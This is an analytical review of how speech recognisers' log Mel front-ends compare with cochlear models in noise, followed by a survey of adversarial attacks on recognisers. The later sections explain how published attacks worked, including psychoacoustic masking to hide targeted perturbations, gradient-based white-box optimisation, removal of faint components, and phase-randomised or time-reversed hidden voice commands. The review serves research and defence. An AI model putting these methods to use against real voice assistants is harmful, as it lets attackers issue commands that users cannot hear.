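Speech is harder to recognise in noise, and hearing scientists have long suspected that phase locking helps. Nobody can switch off phase locking in a human listener, so Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, switched it off in a simulation and trained neural networks on the output.

Saddler and McDermott simulated the ear with the nerve model of Bruce, Erfani and Zilany at 50 places along the cochlea, with 32,000 fibres per ear and random spikes. They changed one setting in the inner hair cells to lower the frequency at which phase locking begins to fail from 3,000 Hz, the usual value for a human ear, to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. The pattern of average firing along the cochlea hardly changed, so the networks lost timing information but kept the information about which frequencies were present. For each setting, they trained ten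 network designs from scratch so that each network could learn to use its input as well as possible.

One set of networks had to locate everyday sounds in noise. Another was given two-second clips of speech in real background noise and had to identify the word in the middle (out of 794) and the speaker (out of 433).

| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Range in which phase locking helped |
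|---|---|---|
| Locating a sound | Average error rose by 6.4 degrees | Up to about 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising a voice | Accuracy fell by 10.5 points | Mostly up to 320 Hz |
| Recognising a word | Accuracy fell by 2.1 points | Up to 320 Hz |

Word recognition barely suffered without phase locking. Saddler and McDermott looked for exceptions by mixing speech with 43 sound textures, such as running water, each 3 dB louder than the speech. Phase locking improved word recognition by 2.3 points on average and by 5 to 8 points in a few textures, whereas the average gain for voice recognition was 14.9 points. On the same mixtures, human listeners got between 25 and 80 per cent of the words right, depending on the texture. The textures that were hard for people were also hard for the networks, with or without phase locking.

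In one experiment, the networks did differ at recognising words. An older study by Kathryn Hopkins and Brian Moore had replaced the fine structure of speech with steady tones in some frequency bands. Listeners tolerated more noise when more bands were left intact, especially when the noise fluctuated. Networks with phase-locking limits of 1,000 or 3,000 Hz showed the same benefit, but those with a limit of 50 Hz showed none. So people probably do use some phase locking to recognise words. The benefit was larger in networks that had also learned to recognise voices (5.8 dB against 4.1), and Saddler and McDermott suggest that people may rely on timing for words partly because the brain uses the same machinery for both tasks.

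A recogniser with a log Mel front-end is roughly comparable to the 50 Hz networks, so this evidence suggests it should do a couple of points worse in noise. The gap may be even smaller, because at low frequencies the front-end's filters are narrow enough to separate a voice's harmonics. Some of the pitch information that the nerve carries in its timing therefore appears in the spectrogram as a pattern of stripes.

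Saddler and McDermott then repeated the experiments with a much simpler model of the ear. It had fixed linear filters, a limit on phase locking, and simple curves for how the three groups of fibres respond to level. Its filters did not broaden with loudness, and neighbouring frequencies did not suppress each other. The results were qualitatively the same throughout and in most cases numerically close, so much of the cochlea's complex behaviour made little difference for these tasks. However, the vocabulary was small and the networks had been trained in noise, whereas a network trained only on clean speech has to rely more on its front-end.

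### Why noise upsets a log Mel spectrogram

Ordinary noise distorts the spectrogram most where the speech has little energy. Suppose a loud band has an energy of 1 and a quiet one 0.0001, and background noise adds 0.01 to both. The base-10 logarithm of the energy rises by 0.004 in the loud band and by 2 in the quiet one. The difference between the two logarithms, which helps to identify a vowel, shrinks from 4 to 2. With a cube root instead of the logarithm, the difference shrinks only from 0.95 to 0.79.

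Engineers have used this fact for years. Kim and Stern (2016), in *Power-Normalized Cepstral Coefficients (PNCC) for Robust Speech Recognition*, replaced the logarithm with a power law, of which the cube root is one example. They also added a stage that estimates and suppresses steady background sound, and another that imitates masking over time. PNCC gave substantially better recognition than MFCCs, the cosine-transformed version of log Mel features, in several kinds of noise and in echoing rooms. It was no less accurate on clean speech and needed only slightly more computation.

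In *Robust Cochlear-Model-Based Speech Recognition*, Russo, Stella and colleagues (2019) compared PNCC with their own front-end, which models the ear more closely. It passed sound through gammatone filters and then a simulated inner hair cell. The recogniser was a hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model that neural networks have since replaced. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, counting inserted words as errors.

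| SNR | MFCC | PNCC | Gammatone and hair cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.6 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| 20 dB | 88.1 | 88.7 | 82.2 |
| 15 dB | 62.9 | 84.1 | 81.3 |
| 10 dB | 26.0 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| 5 dB | 1.5 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| 0 dB | 0.0 | 17.4 | 34.8 |

Both alternatives perform far better than MFCCs once the noise is moderately loud. But the hair-cell features lose nine points on clean speech, and they clearly beat PNCC only at 0 dB, where the speech and the noise are equally strong. PNCC is only loosely modelled on the ear, and part of its advantage must come from its noise suppression, which an engineer could add to any front-end. These results show that the standard features were fragile in an old recogniser, but not that imitating the cochlea is the best remedy.

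### Ear models in front of neural networks

Ó Faoláin and Hines (2025), in *Attention Models and Auditory Transduction Features for Noise Robustness*, ran a cleaner comparison using modern networks. Their front-end simulates the voltages of inner hair cells at 80 places along the cochlea, so it includes compression, suppression between tones and phase locking. They trained the same four network designs twice, once on the raw samples and once on the simulated voltages. The networks had to name the phoneme (the individual speech sound, such as "sh") in each short slice of a recording, out of 39 classes. They were trained on about four hours of clean speech from TIMIT, a standard collection of 630 American speakers reading sentences.

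In quiet, the simulated hair cells made no real difference. On average, they cut the phoneme error rate by 3.9 points when the noise was 10 dB below the speech, and by 3.3 points when it was 10 dB above. The gain varied widely with the type of noise. For one design, white noise at 25 dB raised the error rate from 35.9 to 62.3 per cent with raw samples, but only from 36.4 to 49.2 per cent with hair cells. In street music at 20 dB, the error rates of the two versions differed by 0.3 points.

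Ó Faoláin and Hines also tested a Mel spectrogram, which degraded fastest of all. But it fed a different and much simpler network, so only the comparison between hair cells and raw samples isolates the front-end. They also left out the later stages of a normal recogniser, which use the surrounding speech to correct doubtful sounds and might fix some of the same errors.

Baby and Verhulst asked which property of a cochlear model makes it useful. They built systems that remove noise from speech rather than recognise it. In each system, a network received the noisy sound through one of five cochlear models. It estimated the share of the energy that belonged to speech in each frequency band at each moment, S/(S + W), where S is the speech energy and W the noise energy. Multiplying the noisy spectrogram by these shares suppresses the noise. They trained each system on TIMIT sentences with a single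 type of noise, at SNRs of 6 to 12 dB. They tested it on babble, factory noise and a speech-like test noise at −3, 3 and 9 dB, and scored the cleaned speech on estimated quality, remaining noise and spectral distortion.

All five models did about equally well on the noise used in training. On unfamiliar noise, CARFAC and the transmission-line model were consistently better than the three models whose filters work in parallel. Compression alone doesn't explain this, because two of those three also have it. One of the two only occasionally improved on plain gammatone filters, and the other did best of all on familiar noise but poorly on unfamiliar noise. Baby and Verhulst credit the coupling between neighbouring filters, which in earlier work had raised the SNR of a tone in noise by 2 to 5 dB. Their simplest baseline was the gammatone filterbank, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain over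 log Mel features, and better noise removal doesn't always reduce word errors.

A model of a later stage of hearing gave no such advantage, although it closely matches the biology. Drakopoulos, Pellatt and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling neural coding in the auditory midbrain with high resolution and accuracy*, trained a network to reproduce activity they had recorded in the midbrains of nine anaesthetised gerbils. The network reproduces forward masking, in which one sound weakens the response to the next, and the way neurons shift their range to suit the prevailing sound level. When they used its internal representation as a front-end for phoneme recognition in noise between −20 and 20 dB, it performed about as well as a Mel spectrogram.

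### Simple features and large networks

The usual argument for keeping log Mel features is that a large network with enough data can learn to do whatever the front-end doesn't. A front-end that suppresses background noise helps a network trained only on clean speech, but a network trained on speech from thousands of cafés, cars and offices has already had to learn which changes to disregard. Training cannot restore what a front-end removes, so when data is plentiful it is safer to use one that removes little.

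Recent results on larger systems fit this argument. In *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens*, Tuckute, Kotar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 960 hours of speech to convert sound into a sequence of symbols. One version learned the symbols by predicting a cochleagram, a picture of sound made with filters and compression modelled on the cochlea, and another by predicting a Mel spectrogram. They then measured how consistently each symbol coincided with a single phoneme in recordings from a different collection. The two versions scored nearly the same, 0.3517 with the cochleagram and 0.3473 with the Mel spectrogram, although the cochleagram had 211 frequency channels and the Mel spectrogram had 80. Tuckute and colleagues prefer the cochleagram mostly because it is closer to biology.

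Large recognisers also tolerate front-end changes that were not part of their training. *MelT* (2026) describes a faster way of computing Mel-type features and tests them on Whisper without retraining it. The new features differ noticeably from Whisper's own (their cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means identical in direction). Even so, on 2,620 clean recordings, the error rates of the medium-sized and larger versions were statistically indistinguishable from those with the original features. The fine details of the Mel filters therefore probably matter little to these models' accuracy on clean speech.

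The benefit of ear-like features probably shrinks as training data grow, but the evidence is indirect. The gains in noise were clear with four hours of clean training speech, and the near tie came at 960 hours. An industrial system like FireRedASR2S trains on about 200,000 hours. However, Tuckute and colleagues did not test their symbols in noise, and Drakopoulos and colleagues found a tie with a simple recogniser. None of these experiments varied the amount of data while holding everything else constant.

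The other argument against ear models was that they were slow to run, and it has weakened. Ó Faoláin and Hines avoided the slow calculations of the Bruce model by using a neural network trained to imitate its hair cells. This added 49 seconds to the processing of 48 minutes of speech on a fast graphics processor. *An Efficient Neural Network for Modeling Human Auditory Neurograms for Speech* (2025) presents a network that also imitates the next stage, the model's nerve fibres, but produces their average firing rates without the random spikes. Still, *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025), which tries to replace hand-made features with learned ones, describes log Mel as arguably the most common choice.

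The remaining case for ear-like features is that they may help in conditions the training data did not cover. A change in overall volume is fairly harmless to a log Mel spectrogram, since it shifts every value above the floor by the same amount. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025), however, criticises fixed Mel filters for coping badly with wide variations in loudness, which the cochlea handles by adjusting its response. Unfamiliar noise is a bigger problem because it changes each band by a different amount, and Baby and Verhulst found their gains in such noise. A device with a small network and little training data could well benefit from ear-like features.

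### Ordinary noise and computed noise

All of these experiments used noise chosen without regard to the recogniser. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker chooses every sample for its effect on the output. As a simplified example, suppose a network's choice between two words depends on a weighted sum of the N samples in a recording, Σ w(n) x(n). A perturbation d changes this sum by Σ w(n) d(n). If d is random noise, some samples raise the sum and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. If the attacker makes d proportional to w, every sample changes the sum in the same direction, and the total change is about √N times as large for the same energy.

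One second of speech has 16,000 samples, so the computed perturbation shifts the sum about 126 times as far as random noise of the same level. Random noise would have to be 42 dB louder to match it. Real recognisers are not weighted sums, so the figure for them will differ, but the same principle explains how the perturbations of Nafez and colleagues could ruin transcripts at an SNR of 27 dB or more.

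If a front-end made this network 10 dB less sensitive to everything, the attacker would need a perturbation 10 dB louder, but the 42 dB gap would remain. A front-end might also suppress the patterns typical of traffic or babble and leave the network just as sensitive to the rare pattern an attacker would compute. Good scores in noise therefore can't replace direct attacks on recognisers with ear-like features, such as those by Shah and Raj.

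## Which changes does a recogniser register that a listener does not?

A listener can miss an added sound because it is too faint to hear even in silence, or because louder sound close to it in frequency or time masks it. The log Mel spectrogram has no step that removes such sound, so an inaudible perturbation can still reach the network. Removing the faint parts of a recording also makes some recognisers fail, although people still understand the words.

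### Three limits of hearing

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a listener can detect a tone when there is no other sound. It varies with frequency. A common approximation, with f in kilohertz, is:

Q(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

In silence, the quietest tone a listener can hear is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. A 15 dB hum at 100 Hz is therefore inaudible, while a 15 dB whistle at 3,300 Hz is easy to hear in a silent room. These thresholds are for healthy young ears, and many people have less sensitive hearing.

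In masking across frequency, a loud sound raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, probably in large part through two-tone suppression in the cochlea. A loud low tone masks higher tones more than a loud high tone masks lower ones, because the travelling wave passes through the places tuned to high frequencies on its way to those tuned to low frequencies.

Masking can also occur when two sounds are not simultaneous. Hearing takes a moment to recover after a loud sound stops, so a faint sound in the next 100 to 200 milliseconds may go unheard. This forward masking weakens as the gap between the sounds grows. Most of the earlier studies that Jesteadt, Bacon and Lehman (1982) discuss found it to be stronger between 2,000 and 8,000 Hz, particularly at longer gaps. A loud sound can also mask a faint one that came just before it, but only over a much shorter time.

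### Calculating a masking threshold

Audio engineers calculate masking thresholds to decide what a compressed music file can leave out. The MPEG-1 standard, which introduced the MP3 format, includes a model for this purpose, and people attacking speech recognisers later used models of the same type. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used the formulas below in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

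The model first places each frequency on the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands. With f in kilohertz, the position is:

z(f) = 13 arctan(0.76f) + 3.5 arctan((f/7.5)²)

It then looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest component within half a Bark. A masker with level L at position z₀ produces this threshold at position z:

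T(z) = L − 6.025 − 0.275z₀ + S

The term S makes the threshold fall with distance from the masker:

- At lower frequencies, S = 27 × (z − z₀), a fall of 27 dB per Bark.
- At higher frequencies, S = (−27 + 0.37 × max(L − 40, 0)) × (z − z₀), a slower fall if the masker is louder than 40 dB.

Finally, the model adds up the thresholds from all the maskers and the threshold in quiet, as powers rather than decibels:

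θ = 10 × log10(10^(Q/10) + Σ 10^(T/10))

For example, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.5 Bark. The masking threshold at the tone itself is 70 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.5, or about 62 dB. It falls by 27 − 0.37 × 30 = 15.9 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies and by 27 dB per Bark towards lower ones.

| Frequency | Position | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the 70 dB tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below the tone | 4 dB | 35 dB |
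| 1,000 Hz | At the tone | 3 dB | 62 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above the tone | 3 dB | 46 dB |

With the tone playing, a 40 dB sound near 1,170 Hz is 6 dB below the threshold, so a listener would not hear it. In quiet, the same sound would be clearly audible, at 37 dB above the faintest level a listener can hear. At 850 Hz, a 40 dB sound would be 5 dB above the threshold and probably audible even with the tone playing.

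These thresholds are rough. In a 2006 mailing-list reply under the heading *Spreading in bark scale*, the hearing researcher Bernhard Seeber traced the two-slope shape to a simple model that D. Maiwald published in 1967. Seeber called it a coarse approximation that captures some of the main effects and takes very little computation. Most masking experiments have also used sounds that are long or cover a wide range of frequencies, whereas a perturbation consists of many brief patches, each covering a narrow range.

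The thresholds also depend on how loudly someone plays the recording, which the attacker has to guess. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component at 96 dB, far above the level of a conversation. For a 96 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold falls by only 6.3 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies. A component one Bark above the tone and 20 dB weaker is then 5 dB below the threshold, so it counts as masked. If the listener plays the recording with the tone at 70 dB, the same component is 4 dB above the threshold. However, the calculation is cautious in treating every masker as a pure tone, because noise masks more strongly than tones do.

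### The masked tone in a log Mel spectrogram

The log Mel spectrogram has a filter centred on the 40 dB sound at 1,170 Hz. This filter extends less than 60 Hz to either side, and the loud tone is 170 Hz away. The short analysis window lets some of the loud tone's energy leak into the filter, but very little at that distance, so the faint sound dominates the band. In the ear, however, the place tuned to 1,170 Hz also responds strongly to the loud tone.

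Because the front-end takes a logarithm, the faint sound also gets a large value. With the loudest band at 70 dB, Whisper's floor is at −10 dB, so the range is 80 dB, or 8 base-10 logarithmic units. If the band previously contained only room noise at 10 dB, adding the inaudible 40 dB sound raises its value from 2 to 5 units above the floor.

An engineer could add a step that deletes masked sound, but the standard front-end has no such step, so the network has to learn which values to disregard. Training on ordinary recordings does little to teach it to disregard patterns that only an attacker would produce.

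### Balancing two aims

Qin and colleagues combine the two aims of a hidden targeted attack, the chosen transcript and an unheard perturbation, in a single quantity to be made as small as possible:

total = transcription loss + α × audibility loss

The transcription loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to the attacker's phrase. The audibility loss is the number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, averaged over frequencies, with zero counted wherever it stays under the threshold. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses. If α is too high, the perturbation is inaudible but the transcript stays correct, and if it is too low, the recogniser outputs the attacker's phrase but people hear noise.

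The attacker reduces the total with the same kind of calculation that trains a neural network. In training, a program works out how each of the network's parameters affects the error and adjusts them. In a white-box attack, the program keeps the parameters fixed and works out how each sample of the sound affects the total, then adjusts the sound slightly and repeats.

This calculation has to pass through the front-end, which is not very difficult because the front-end's steps are ordinary mathematical functions. The logarithm even helps the attacker, because it makes the features most sensitive where the recording is quietest.

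### From quiet perturbations to masked ones

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser whose front-end computed MFCC-type features. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and chose ten wrong target phrases at random for each. All 1,000 attacks made DeepSpeech output the exact target phrase.

The attack limited how loud the perturbation could be but used no model of masking. On average, the perturbation's highest peak was 31 dB below that of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its height, and in 95 per cent of cases it was between 15 and 45 dB below. These figures compare peaks, so they are not signal-to-noise ratios.

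The loudness of the perturbation needed depended on the task. It had to be about 0.1 dB louder for each extra character in the target phrase. Making the recogniser transcribe classical music with no speech in it as a chosen phrase took a louder perturbation, at 20 dB below the peak. Making it output nothing was easiest, with perturbations more than 45 dB below the peak. A single large adjustment to the sound never produced a chosen phrase, so real recognisers are harder to steer than a simple weighted sum, and the attacker needs many small steps.

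Carlini and Wagner called the perturbations nearly inaudible but ran no formal listening test. Qin and colleagues later tested the same method with listeners, and most heard noise.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used masking to decide where a perturbation could go. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds and a separate search finds the words. The front-end took the logarithm of a plain spectrum, without Mel bands. The researchers calculated hearing thresholds with the MP3 model, then varied how far the perturbation could exceed them. They also timed the hidden phrase to suit the original recording.

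The table gives their results for speech after 500 rounds of adjustment. A low WER here means the attack succeeded, and the SNR figures include only successful attacks.

| Permitted excess over the threshold | WER against the attacker's phrase | Average excess | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
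| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Keeping the perturbation near the threshold made the attack much harder. Even in the strictest setting, the perturbation exceeded the threshold in places, partly because a change at one frequency spreads to neighbouring frequencies. SNR is a poor guide to audibility here, since the strictest setting has a lower SNR than the 20 dB setting.

Schönherr and colleagues reported success in up to 98 per cent of cases, but in a different test that allowed up to 5,000 rounds. They reached that rate for speech with a permitted excess of 40 dB. The lowest rate in that test was 91 per cent, for music with no permitted excess. So an attacker with enough computing time could usually succeed under the strict limit too, although each extra round tends to add some noise.

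Listeners understood the altered speech as well as the original. Twenty-two people, none of them native English speakers, transcribed recordings through headphones in a soundproof room. Their word error rate was 12.59 per cent for the original recordings and 12.61 per cent for the altered ones, and nobody detected a hidden phrase. When they heard the perturbation alone, they recognised no speech in it.

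But people could still hear that the sounds had been altered. Schönherr and colleagues asked another 30 listeners to rate the quality of altered sounds against the originals, and kept the results of 27. These listeners rated perturbations shaped by the hearing thresholds clearly better than unshaped ones, but usually rated the original higher still. The shaped perturbation was barely noticeable in one recording of birdsong.

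Qin and colleagues made perturbations that were closer to inaudible. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser in which one neural network converts spectral features directly into text. For each of 1,000 recordings of people reading audiobooks, they chose a target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed every altered recording as its target sentence, although it had transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

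One study first found small perturbations that made the recogniser output target phrases, then reshaped them to fit under the masking threshold. It tested the reshaped perturbations on 80 people recruited online and compared them with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method for the same phrases.

| Question to listeners | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
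| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard only the altered recording, as a real victim would, speech with masked perturbations was statistically indistinguishable from clean speech. Given the original for comparison, listeners told the two apart more often than chance. The perturbations were therefore partly audible, as expected from the rough thresholds and the assumed playback level.

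Masking makes a perturbation harder to hear, but the recogniser's weakness doesn't depend on it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on newer networks. It succeeded every time on five of them, with SNRs between 32 and 40 dB. Two older recurrent networks were harder to attack, with success rates of 66 and 91 per cent at much lower SNRs. Adding the masking stage changed the SNR by no more than 3 dB. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper, though larger, was no more robust to untargeted attacks than earlier recognisers.

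### Playing the sound through air

All these attacks fed the altered recording directly into the recogniser. When a recording is played aloud instead, the loudspeaker, room and microphone change the sound. Walls reflect delayed copies of it, and each frequency arrives with a different strength and phase. This disrupts the perturbation, which depends on tiny changes being precisely aligned. Speech remains recognisable because its important features are much larger, and because listeners are used to echoes and recognisers have been trained on recordings that contain them.

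Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played aloud. Qin and colleagues could make perturbations that survived echoes in simulated rooms or ones that people missed, but not ones that did both. Carlini and Wagner's method and Qin and colleagues' own masked perturbations both had a success rate of zero in these rooms. When Qin and colleagues computed perturbations to work across many simulated rooms at once, the success rate in new simulated rooms rose to between 63 and 65 per cent, but every listener heard noise. With masking added as well, the success rate was about 50 per cent, and 83 per cent of listeners heard noise, compared with 6 per cent for clean recordings.

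Attacks on Kaldi soon moved from simulated to real rooms. *Imperio* (2019) reported targeted attacks that worked through a loudspeaker in rooms the attacker had not measured, even without a direct path to the microphone. Hearing thresholds could only make these perturbations less noticeable. Inaudible perturbations are therefore mainly a danger in audio files that a recogniser receives directly, such as uploaded recordings and the sound of online videos.

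### Taking faint sound away

An attacker can also target a recogniser by removing the faint parts of speech. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues split a recording into components, discarded the weakest and rebuilt the sound from the rest. One version used a Fourier transform, so the components were single frequencies. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

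This is an untargeted black-box attack, guided only by the recogniser's transcripts. The attacker removes more of the sound while the transcript stays correct and restores some when it goes wrong, to keep the result as close to the original as possible. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues needed at most 15 queries per word.

The researchers tested recordings of the 1,000 most common English words on five recognisers, including commercial ones from Google and Facebook. On each recogniser, they could cause errors in at least 85 per cent of the words with less distortion than a second-generation mobile phone call introduces. Plain white noise caused errors in only 35 per cent of 100 words on Google's recogniser, and it reduced the sound quality almost to the bottom of a standard five-point scale.

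Altering a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, could also make a recogniser get later words wrong, because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. By a rough estimate, one altered sound led Facebook's recogniser to get seven of the next ten words wrong and Google's to get two wrong. The Fourier version worked best on vowels. Many altered recordings still caused errors after being sent over a mobile network, which is unusual for adversarial sound.

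The listening evidence is weaker than the attack results. Sixty-one people heard a conversation by telephone, with some parts altered, and wrote down what they heard. They were right 98 per cent of the time for normal parts and 90 per cent for altered ones. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues reported no significant difference because they had set a 1 per cent significance level. The p-value was 0.024, which would have been significant at the more usual 5 per cent level. The test measured only whether people understood the words, which they can do even when they notice that the sound is odd.

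Later tests suggest that the attack works best on recordings that are already poor. Olivier and Raj tried it on clean audiobook speech and found that it had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB and was easy to hear below that level. They suggest that the original recordings were harder for recognisers even before the attack. *DistriBlock* (2023) also found a real threat only at the strongest of three settings, an SNR of about 10 dB.

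Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues attribute the errors to what the networks had learned. People can identify a word from its strongest components. A network trained to reduce its error on transcribed speech will use anything that helps, including faint components that people ignore, and it fails when those components are missing.

*Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, offers another explanation. It points out that natural recordings never contain completely empty frequencies, so a network's training data doesn't include them. The emptiness itself might then cause the error, whether or not the missing components carried useful information. A log Mel front-end would make this worse, since a band that loses nearly all its energy can drop by several units on the logarithmic scale.

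They tested this idea by adding faint random noise to the altered recordings. The noise fills the empty frequencies but cannot restore lost information about the words. On Google's recogniser, the original attack spoiled more than 90 per cent of the recordings before the distortion reached the level of a second-generation mobile call. It spoiled only about half once the noise was added.

The recovery is hard to explain if the recogniser just needed the missing components, so many of the errors probably occurred because the empty gaps were unlike its training data. This doesn't explain all the errors, because half the recordings still failed. In those, the recogniser may have needed the faint speech, or the noise that filled the gaps may also have been unlike its training data.

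A network's sensitivity to missing faint sound depends on the recordings it learned from as well as on the features it receives. When Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues trained small keyword recognisers on altered recordings, the attack became less effective, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 85 to 79 per cent with the mildest alteration and to 38 per cent with the strongest.

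## Which changes does a listener hear that a recogniser misses?

A log Mel spectrogram drops the phase of each frequency, adds neighbouring frequencies together and contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. Sounds that differ only in these ways can have the same or nearly the same features, even when people hear them as quite different. In 2016 and 2019, researchers used this weakness to make distorted spoken commands that recognisers still transcribed, including some that almost no listener could understand. Attacks with ultrasound and laser light also make a recogniser respond to commands that nobody hears, but they exploit the microphone, not the front-end.

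### A click and a burst of noise

Suppose a window of 400 samples is silent except for a single sample with the value 1. A listener would hear a click. The window's Fourier transform is X(k) = e^(−2πikm/400), where m is the click's position, so the strength |X(k)| is 1 at every frequency. The position affects only the phase, which the front-end discards.

If every strength stays at 1 but the phases are chosen at random, the new wave has the same total energy spread over all 400 samples, so the size of a typical sample is only 1/√400, or 0.05. It sounds like a very short burst of hiss. If we ignore the taper that the front-end applies first, the click and the burst have the same strength at every frequency and therefore identical features in that window.

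Discarding phase makes sense because moving a microphone or changing rooms shifts the phases of different frequencies by different amounts without changing the words.

The Mel bands lose further detail, mostly at high frequencies. Each triangular filter covers about seven of the transform's frequencies near 4,000 Hz and about 13 at the top of the range. Energy can move between these frequencies without changing the features, as long as the weighted sums in the overlapping bands stay the same.

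A filter removes sound above 8,000 Hz before sampling, so a 10,000 Hz whistle that a young listener can easily hear does not affect the features.

### What overlapping windows preserve

The click and the burst match in one window, but not in a whole spectrogram, because neighbouring windows overlap. If the first window starts at sample 0 and the click is at sample 300, only that window and the next contain the click. The burst fills samples 0 to 399, so parts of it appear in five windows. The taper also helps to locate the click, because the ratio between the click's energy in the two windows depends on its position. Here, the taper leaves 25 per cent of the click's energy in the first window and 63 per cent in the second.

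Each step adds 160 new samples, and the Fourier transform produces 201 strengths. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, the overlapping spectra nearly always determine the sound, except for whether the wave is upside down, which listeners can rarely hear. In 1984, Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published a widely used method for estimating a wave from such strengths.

The Mel bands then reduce the 201 strengths to 80 values, half the number of new samples, so many different waves fit the same features exactly. The loss matters less for speech than one might expect from this count. Many speech synthesisers generate a Mel spectrogram and then use a neural network to turn it into sound. The network fills in the missing detail from what it learned in training, and the results can sound natural.

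A log Mel spectrogram also keeps far more detail than Shannon and colleagues' listeners needed to understand speech, so a sound that exactly matched the features of a clear command should usually be understandable. To make a command that people can't understand, an attacker probably has to change the features as well as the sound, and rely on the trained model still recognising the command.

### Speech turned into noise

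*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of processing a command so that it keeps the features a recogniser needs but becomes hard for people to understand. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea further. Its black-box version reduced a command to MFCCs and rebuilt a sound from those features alone.

They played the commands to two phones running Google's recogniser, with background noise 15 dB quieter than the commands. They also paid online workers to write down what they heard. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the phones recognised the command, and the percentage in which the workers understood it.

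| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, altered speech | People, normal speech | People, altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" became much harder for people to understand without becoming harder for the phones to recognise. People understood the altered "Call 911" more often than the phones recognised it, although the researchers had thought it unintelligible.

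The white-box version targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that used a statistical model instead of a neural network. Carlini and colleagues first searched for sounds whose MFCCs closely matched those of a normal command, but the results were no better than in the black-box attack. They then accepted any features that the model would score as the right sequence of speech sounds, even if each sound was unnaturally short.

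This worked far better. Sphinx recognised one such command, played through a loudspeaker, in 82 of 100 attempts. People grasped the meaning of the altered commands in 1 of 377 transcriptions, compared with 74 per cent for normal speech. When the researchers put an altered command between two ordinary phrases, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to write it down.

The comparison suggests that the model's tolerance of unusual features mattered more than the information missing from them. Sphinx accepted the successful commands even though their features were unlike those of normal speech. Later work on model metamers applied a similar idea to the inner stages of neural networks. The white-box attack had limited practical use because making one command took about 32 hours and the result suited only one loudspeaker.

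### Twelve systems without knowledge of the model

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) made hidden commands in seconds, without any knowledge of the model. They tested 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten were speech recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and two identified speakers by their voices.

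They tried four changes, alone and in combination:

- Reversing very short stretches of the wave
- Randomising the phases
- Adding loud tones above the frequencies that recognisers keep
- Speeding up the speech

The first two changes work because the front-end discards phase, and the third works because of the front-end's frequency limit. Speeding up the speech does alter the features, so that change works only if the model can recognise fast speech.

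For every phrase they tried on each system, the researchers found at least one altered version that the system accepted. They needed fewer than ten queries for the proprietary systems. They also played some of the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from a microphone. Seven recognisers correctly transcribed 35 of 39 recordings, although one of them first failed on all its recordings and needed milder versions.

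Reversing short stretches of audio distorted the speech most while keeping it intelligible to the recognisers. Randomising the phases worked less often, because the researchers had to choose Fourier transform settings without knowing which ones each recogniser used.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe the features of normal and altered commands as virtually identical. Reversing a whole window preserves the strength of every frequency, but reversing several pieces within a window changes how the pieces add up and leaves jumps where they join. The broad shape of the spectrum can survive, but the models must have tolerated some differences.

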